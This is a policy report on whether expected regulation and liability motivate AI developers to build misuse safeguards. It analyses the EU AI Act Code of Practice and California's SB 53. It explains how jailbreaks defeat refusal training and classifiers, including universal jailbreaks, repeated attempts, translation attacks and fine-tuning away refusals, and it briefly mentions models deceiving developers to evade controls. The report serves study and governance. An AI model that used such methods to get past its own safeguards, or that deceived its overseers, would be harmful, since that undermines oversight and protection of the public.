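# Expected regulation and liability as motives for AI developers to invest in misuse safeguards

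## Misuse safeguards, robustness and the laws that bear on them

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, such as instructions for making a pathogen or code for breaking into a power company's network. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers were building such safeguards before any law required them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has put duties on the makers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, followed in January 2026. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon might also have to pay damages.

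It matters in practice how much of developers' spending on safeguards is due to the law, because safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of government testing, a model's general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. A safeguard's strength seemed to depend mostly on how much effort and money the developer had put into it.

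### The layers of a safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers show it examples of requests to decline, then reward it for the kinds of answer that human or AI raters prefer. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training, and that clever wording alone can get round it. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) accordingly treats refusal training as a first line of defence and describes separate classifiers as standard on frontier models, the most capable of their day.

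A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that scores text for danger. An input classifier checks the user's request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Running these checks on every message takes a lot of computation, so developers look for lighter ways to decide which messages need closer checking. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Anthropic. It starts with a probe, a very simple test on the main model's internal activity, and sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier.

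Account monitoring covers what a user does over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warn the user, then ban the account, and have a human reviewer report the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Real deployments use similar measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that OpenAI released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement.

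Vetted access lets people with a good reason get some of the help that safeguards would otherwise block. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a verified medical researcher working on vaccines, who gets a version of the model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

Suppose a biology teacher whose account has no history of suspicious requests asks a chatbot why the flu vaccine has to change every year. The question mentions a virus, but the input classifier gives it a low danger score and lets it through. The model, which was trained to explain vaccines but refuse to help make pathogens, answers. As it writes about how flu strains mutate, the output classifier scores each stretch of text, and none scores high enough to stop the reply. If a vaccine researcher then asks for much finer detail about one strain, a classifier may well block the reply even though the purpose is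 legitimate, and the researcher will have to apply for vetted access.

Safeguards also need upkeep. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats maintenance as a separate category, alongside controls inside the system and controls on access to it. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example pays rewards for reported weaknesses and retrains its models every 24 hours to fix them. None of this helps once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone running a private copy can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training.

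### Jailbreaks and weapons uplift

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks work for only a single question, but a universal jailbreak works across most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* singles out universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk because a weapons project raises many questions, and someone who needs a new jailbreak for each one will lose a great deal of time.

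Weapons uplift is the increase in someone's ability to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon when they have a model, compared with what they could do without it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group that had only the internet. A feasible protocol is one step towards a weapon, though still a long way from one.

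Safeguards reduce uplift by making a model's help slow or risky to get. Clymer and colleagues calculate this effect by estimating how much time novices are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of time, with and without the model. Safeguards increase the time needed with the model. If getting around them takes longer than the model's answers would save, the novice gains nothing by using it.

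### Three measures of robustness

Robustness is how well a safeguard holds when skilled people try to defeat it. The most common measure is the attack success rate, which the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines as the share of evaluated responses that break the rules under attack. The benchmark also reports a baseline, the rate at which the model breaks the rules when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paper used attack success rates to measure what each layer contributed. About 16% of a sample of attack prompts succeeded against a model without safety training, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

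Another measure is the number of hours an expert needs to find a working jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute broke one system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while another, released six months later, took over 7 hours and a new method. Hours are easier to relate to real attackers than percentages, but they depend heavily on who is attacking and what counts as success. Paid outsiders spent about 1,700 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final system. One attack, found after 30 hours, got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, and nobody got all eight. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report no universal jailbreak, although they also cite a looser definition that requires answers to only a majority of questions. An earlier version passed the same kind of test, but experts working outside the reward programme then used automated tools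 to find universal jailbreaks for it.

The third measure is the wrongful refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. The other two mean little without it, because a model that refused every question about biology would be very hard to attack but useless to a teacher. Anthropic's first classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and compute use by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% of real traffic. That figure includes justified refusals, so the wrongful share is smaller.

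### Why a low success rate can hide a weak safeguard

Testers often run a fixed set of harmful requests, with fixed attack wordings, against each new model. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), ready-made attack templates almost never worked on the two models, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time. The *Constitutional Classifiers* paper gives a similar warning about the results for its improved system, because the attackers had written their prompts against a different system.

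Attackers can also repeat a request. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that when p = 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. They also gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When they made each request once, the stricter of their automated judges classified no answers as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, it classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, though some of the output was incoherent.

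An average attack success rate can hide a serious failure. If 99 of 100 attack templates never work and one works on every question, the average is 1%, but the safeguard is worthless against anyone who has the one that works. The choice of test requests can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that classifiers that scored well on standard tests were weakest on requests that implied a harmful aim without stating it, which were also the requests the model was most willing to answer.

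An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language, and got a success rate of 96.0% from a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal. A judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave a rate of 2.7%. On one of the models, most of the supposed successes just translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the careless use of such figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing under the same conditions, and if the judge is accurate. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a low reported rate unless the developer also says how many attempts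 it allowed and how they were judged.

### The legal regimes

The EU's strictest model rules apply to systemic-risk models. For now, these are general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI Act requires their developers to assess and mitigate serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how. Regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and says xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

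SB 53 mainly imposes publication and reporting requirements. The table takes SB 53's thresholds and penalties from *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, is much older than either statute and is not specific to AI. Someone injured by a weapon that a model helped to build would probably allege negligence, meaning that the developer took less care than a court expects of a reasonable developer.

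| Regime | Whom it binds | Since when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic-risk models | Developers that offer models above 10^25 training operations in the EU | 2 August 2025 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the fuller duties apply only to those with yearly revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
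| Tort law | Any developer that owes a duty of care to the people harmed | No start date; courts apply existing rules | Injured people, who sue for damages |

New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California does not yet require models to meet a safety standard before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but in September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a new bill intended to slow AI development and manage its risks. The details of SB 53 are also unsettled, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing it to matter well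 outside the state. Developers planning next year's safeguards have to guess how these rules will turn out, and their guesses may affect their spending as much as the rules already in force.

### Other motives and the counterfactual question

Some of developers' reasons for building safeguards have little to do with law. If investigators traced an attack to a chatbot's advice, the developer would lose the trust of users and investors long before any court ruled. Business customers want a supplier that will not embarrass them, but they also dislike wrongful refusals, so they push both for and against stricter safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues say that the refusals and computing costs of Anthropic's first classifiers limited their use in practice. Companies that hope to sell to governments or influence the next law also want good relations with them, which may be part of why Anthropic had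 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, attack versions of the new system. Some of the people who build safeguards presumably do it because they think the danger is real, a motive that could be large but that outsiders can hardly measure.

Laws in force cannot fully explain why developers invest in misuse safeguards, because some of that investment came before those laws applied. Anthropic published its first safety framework, a written policy on severe risks and the safeguards they call for, in 2023, and its first classifier paper in January 2025. Both came before the EU's model rules applied and before SB 53 existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such published policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. But the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, so a developer working on classifiers in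 the winter of 2024–25 could have anticipated its duties.

Judging the law requires asking what the developer would have built without it. Take a company that runs an output classifier and describes it in reports to regulators. If its business customers would have insisted on the classifier anyway, the law has added paperwork but no protection. If the company would otherwise have covered biology but not cyberattacks, the law has added the cyber coverage. If it would otherwise have dropped the classifier when a cheaper competitor appeared, the law has preserved a safeguard the company built for other reasons. These cases look the same from outside. The motives also mix, since SB 53 forbids materially false statements about a published framework and so gives legal force to promises a developer may have made for its reputation.

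Any assessment of whether the law motivates developers to invest in safeguards has to start with what each law requires, because a duty to write a report and a duty to withstand attack give a developer different reasons to spend. The next step is to compare the cost of the safeguard with the expected cost of breaking the law, including the chance that anyone would detect and punish the breach. It is worth looking for changes in what developers did, and asking whether another motive explains them better, only after making that comparison. Attack tests come last, since a developer can respond to a law and still build a safeguard that fails.

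## What the EU Code of Practice requires of a safeguard

### The binding rule and the voluntary Code

Article 55 of the AI Act is the binding rule for systemic-risk models. It requires developers to evaluate each model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Developers must also document that testing, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and keep the model secure against intruders. The article does not mention jailbreaks or classifiers, and it does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk.

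The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code and published the final text on 10 July 2025, after nine months of work. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation and several hundred more on the first two drafts.

Signing the voluntary Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Only a harmonised standard brings a formal presumption of conformity. The objectives in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Any presumption in favour of signatories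 therefore depends on how the Act is enforced. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, but the AI Office could in principle find that a developer had followed every measure and still broken Article 55.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the Code's section on safeguards. It has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, and four appendices. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Misuse safeguards matter most for weapons and cyberattacks, where the risks covered by the Code include models that significantly lower the barriers facing malicious actors.

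Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define tiers of danger for each of these risks, based on what the model can do. The third draft gave the example of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-funded state agency, at no greater cost than human experts. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer outlines in its safety framework which safeguards it would need at each tier.

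Tiers describe a model's capabilities, so the requirement to make tiers measurable applies to those capabilities and not to the strength of the model's safeguards. A developer can add other metrics, such as the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, but does not have to.

The developer must also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, for tests that failed to reveal everything the model could do, and for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A developer whose filters stopped 99% of attacks in testing could not assume that they would keep stopping 99%. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify how wide it should be.

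Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, as necessary, restrict, withhold or recall the model. This is the chapter's strictest clause on paper, but the developer writes the criteria itself, although it has to justify them to the AI Office, which would notice a clearly unreasonable threshold.

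Measure 5.1 directly requires safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of that pressure. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that the preceding term requires, so a safeguard that is not sufficiently robust cannot be appropriate, however well the developer has documented it.

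The glossary does not define "sufficiently". The measure is part of Commitment 5, under which safeguards are meant to keep systemic risks acceptable, and Measure 4.1 leaves the developer to decide what is acceptable. A safeguard is therefore robust enough if it reduces the risk to a level the developer considers acceptable.

The definition of "appropriate" offers some outside check because it refers to best practice, the state of the art, or methods that go beyond it. Best practice means whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept as working best. If most of them ran output classifiers on biology questions, a competitor that relied on refusal training alone would struggle to call its safeguards appropriate. But if the whole industry's safeguards were weak, best practice would be a low standard. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the chapter, adds that appropriate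 measures will "often" require at least the state of the art.

The measure does not require any particular safeguard. Its examples are input and output filters, refusal training, removing dangerous material from training data, and limiting access to vetted users. But the developer must take account of how it releases the model. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on filters, so it needs safeguards that survive further training, or a convincing case that the model is not dangerous without them.

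### Testing under attack

Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards, including under attack. They must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more the case for release relies on the safeguards, the more testing they need. A developer can test its classifiers lightly if it argues that its model knows too little to help build a weapon, but it must test them much harder if it concedes that the model could help and relies on the classifiers to prevent this.

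The rest of Appendix 3 covers test quality. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. They need enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Results must be reproducible, and the glossary recommends running tests several times under different conditions. Repeated runs could expose safeguards that block a request once but fail when an attacker repeats it.

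Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on who should count as qualified and independent.

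Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers the period after release. The developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can compare the two to see how much harm the safeguards prevent and what an attacker would gain by defeating them. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 working days. The access requirement, too, does not apply to a similarly safe or safer model.

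### The Model Report

Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires it to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.3, it must describe every safeguard, explain how each satisfies Measure 5.1 and state the safeguards' limitations. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities.

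The report must include all evaluation results that bear on the risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This gives a regulator much of the information needed to interpret an attack success rate. If the rate is low, an official could read some of the outputs to check whether the judge had marked harmful ones as harmless.

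If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification for release but need not include the account of safeguards under Measure 7.3. The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

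### Which clauses require resistance

The clauses differ in what would count as a breach. Some require a safeguard to resist attack, while others require the developer to produce documents, including test results.

| Clause | How a developer could break it | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1 | Writing tiers that nobody can measure, or leaving no margin for circumvented safeguards | Documents |
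| Measure 4.2 | Releasing a model without having found its risks acceptable | Resistance, where acceptability depends on safeguards |
| Measure 5.1 | Relying on safeguards that are not sufficiently robust | Resistance |
| Appendix 3.3 | Testing safeguards too narrowly or with outdated attacks | Documents: test results |
| Appendix 3.5 | Using no outside evaluators when neither exception applies | Documents: outside test results |
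| Measure 3.5 | Denying outside evaluators adequate access after release | Documents: later test results |
| Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | Omitting a safeguard, a relevant result or a known limitation | Documents |

The testing clauses are hard to classify. Testing is more than paperwork, since a team that finds a jailbreak will often fix it. But a developer satisfies Appendix 3.3 by testing properly, even if the safeguard fails the test. A bad result can put the developer in breach only under Measures 4.2 and 5.1, the clauses that depend most on the developer's own judgment of acceptable risk.

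### The missing pass mark

The Code does not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack, and it does not forbid releasing a model with a known universal jailbreak. Its rules on the theft of model weights are more specific. They require developers to plan for attackers that include a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For jailbreaks, each developer chooses the attackers when it writes its risk scenarios, although the drafters could have specified them here too, for instance as two skilled people working for a month.

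A company could have met a fixed number by choosing weak attacks or a lenient judge. The drafters were worried about this kind of gaming, and they explain in the third draft that they removed several performance indicators because of it. They also dropped one based on engineering hours, which they thought unsuited to many companies and insufficient in any case.

The drafters also chose to let developers write their own tiers. The second draft would have put tiers on a fixed scale comparable between companies, but the drafters removed this requirement because it conflicted with the flexibility they had given signatories. Two developers with equally capable models can therefore place them in different tiers and apply different safeguards. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, finds that biological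 risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends that developers report how robust their safeguards are against biological misuse and link each capability threshold to a named response. It also finds that vetted access can materially change a model's biological risk but that evaluators have considered it less consistently.

Signatories to the Code have to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, explain how they decided to proceed and keep records of their key decisions for the AI Office. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers do not have to disclose, as decisions, their choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. These requirements make that claim slightly overstated for signatories. But the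 Code contains no rule on when to stop testing, and a developer that stopped shortly before its testers would have found a jailbreak could have a Model Report that shows no problems.

The lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model leave another gap. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full process or one that was on the market before the Code was published, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the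 reference even if nobody tested its safeguards in the way the Code now requires.

The exemption removes the duty to use outside evaluators, who would be most likely to discover that a new model's safeguards were weaker. Measures 4.2 and 5.1 still apply. The exemption probably matters little for a developer's most powerful new model, which will usually outscore its predecessors, and more for cheaper models released alongside it.

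### What changed after the third draft

The third draft had a narrower exemption, which covered only models derived directly from a safe model, for example by further training. The safe model also had to have gone through the Code's risk process. The drafters warned that an overly broad definition could open "a big loop-hole". The final text broadened the definition anyway, but it added a comparison of dangerous capabilities, whereas the draft had compared only general capabilities.

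The main commitment on safeguards also became more flexible. In the third draft, signatories committed to proportionate, "state-of-the-art" safeguards that would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and further where appropriate. The final commitment requires "appropriate" safeguards that keep risks acceptable. Since "appropriate" can mean best practice, which the glossary places below the state of the art, a developer has more room to argue that an ordinary safeguard is enough.

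The draft would also have required developers to define a tier at which the risk became unacceptable, particularly without appropriate safeguards. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not yet reached. The draft required the safety framework to describe the conditions in which safeguards could be expected to fail. The final text puts the equivalent duties in the Model Report, so the AI Office learns about a safeguard's weak points model by model, often close to release, rather than from a general policy written beforehand.

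The final text is stricter in one respect than the third draft, which had dropped a fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations. Developers must now update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. Safeguards can weaken as attackers learn, so regular updates may be more useful than a stricter commitment made once.

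### A universal jailbreak after 40 hours

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that has reached the developer's risk tier for biological weapons. The developer accepts that the model could help a novice and relies on classifiers to prevent that help. Outside evaluators attack the system and, after 40 hours, find a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most of their questions about pathogens.

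Under Appendix 3.3, the developer must take the finding into account as evidence that attackers can get round its safeguards. The appendix does not indicate whether 40 hours is a good result. It is well above the 7 hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed to break one system. But the Code suggests 20 working days for an evaluation, which is 160 hours at eight hours a day, so the jailbreak appeared after a quarter of that time, and some of those hours would go on preparation and analysis.

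The developer must then decide whether its safety margin covers the finding. It might argue that a novice would give up long before 40 hours, and that account monitoring would ban anyone who sent so many suspicious requests. A sceptic could reply that attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, and that once somebody publishes the jailbreak, others need only minutes to use it. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to consider circumvention but does not settle this disagreement.

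If the developer concludes that the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The developer could also restrict the release, perhaps by blocking most biology questions for users it has not vetted. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable, it can release the model with the jailbreak still working. It might instead train the classifiers to block that one jailbreak and argue that it need not invite the evaluators back. The AI Office could object that the safeguards were not "sufficiently robust" under Measure 5.1. A recital supports this objection by requiring everyone to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, but the Office would have no agreed number to cite.

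The developer has far less freedom over what it reports. The Model Report must include the result, the limitation it revealed, any available report by the evaluators, and an explanation of whether and how their findings influenced the decision. However, a developer that uses the 15-day extension could already be selling the model when it submits the detailed account of the safeguards.

If evaluators find the jailbreak after release, the developer must update the Model Report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the finding has "materially undermined" its case for release. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so, and must send the AI Office the new version within five working days of approving it. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict or recall the model as necessary. The Code sets firmer deadlines once harm has occurred. If the developer learns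 that its model was involved in someone's death, it must send an initial report within ten days, and the final report must analyse how the safeguards failed.

### Signatories, refusers and fines

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories. Besides the large American developers, they include Amazon, IBM, Cohere of Canada and Mistral AI of France. The safety chapter applies only to makers of systemic-risk models, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies it binds. The chapter's lead drafters say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the final text. They also urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Without staff who can attack a model themselves, the Office would have to rely on developers' own claims about whether a safeguard is sufficiently robust.

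xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has the same commitments on safeguards as a full signatory but must show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Neither is Meta. Mondaq, a legal news site, quotes a statement of July 2025 by Joel Kaplan, the company's head of international affairs, that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Signatories can also leave, since the Commission allows them to withdraw at any time.

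A developer that refuses to sign the Code must show that it complies with Article 55 through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The European Commission says the developer must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about its methods. GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives. The developer can therefore argue for a different kind of safeguard, but it will find it hard to avoid comparison with the Code.

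The maximum fine is the same whether or not a developer signs the Code. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

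The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code, and only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It considers commitments made under the Code when setting the amount. A weak safeguard could lead to a fine if it meant the developer had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to the model, ignoring a corrective measure, or giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Officials can often prove that an answer was incomplete by comparing it with the developer's own files, but to prove that a safeguard was too weak they would first have to establish how strong it needed to be.

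## What SB 53 and other US state laws require

SB 53 leaves the strength of safeguards almost entirely up to developers. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. California enacted the law in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care.

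### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. Smaller companies with frontier models must still publish a basic report at release, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about risk, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

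Computing power is a poor guide to the quality of a model's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below SB 53's computing threshold, although they were far more vulnerable to jailbreaking in US government tests than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

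The framework only has to address catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Cyberattacks and these other crimes count only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

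The human oversight condition leaves a large gap for misuse. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious code but runs the attack itself, humans are in charge throughout, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. A developer that cared only about SB 53 would therefore have a reason to build biology classifiers but much less reason to build ones that stop hackers. The EU Code has no such condition for cyberattacks.

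The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer could argue that a protocol its model gave out was already in the scientific literature. The state could reply that a dozen scattered papers are not similar in form to a single set of instructions with answers to follow-up questions, which would help a novice most.

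### The duties and the penalty

A large developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten topics. Four directly concern misuse safeguards: setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations when a model may pose a catastrophic risk, reviewing whether those mitigations are adequate before release, and using third parties to assess them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

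A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

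Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
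- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not include jailbreaks among the incidents that developers must report. A developer that discovers a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons does not have to report it to the state unless catastrophic harm follows, even if people are already using it. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but these do not cover use by customers.

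SB 53's whistleblower rules give the state another way to learn of problems. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A product engineer who notices that a colleague has switched off a classifier might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report breaches of SB 53.

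The statute also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so if a company broke the same promise on five releases, the state could argue for five penalties and the company for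 one.

### Why the developer's own promises matter

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations", but it does not define adequacy. This is the closest it comes to a standard. It does not set a maximum attack success rate or require any particular safeguard, and it does not mention jailbreaks. The EU Code's phrase "sufficiently robust" goes further, although it is also undefined. The California legislature's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections of SB 53 do not require it.

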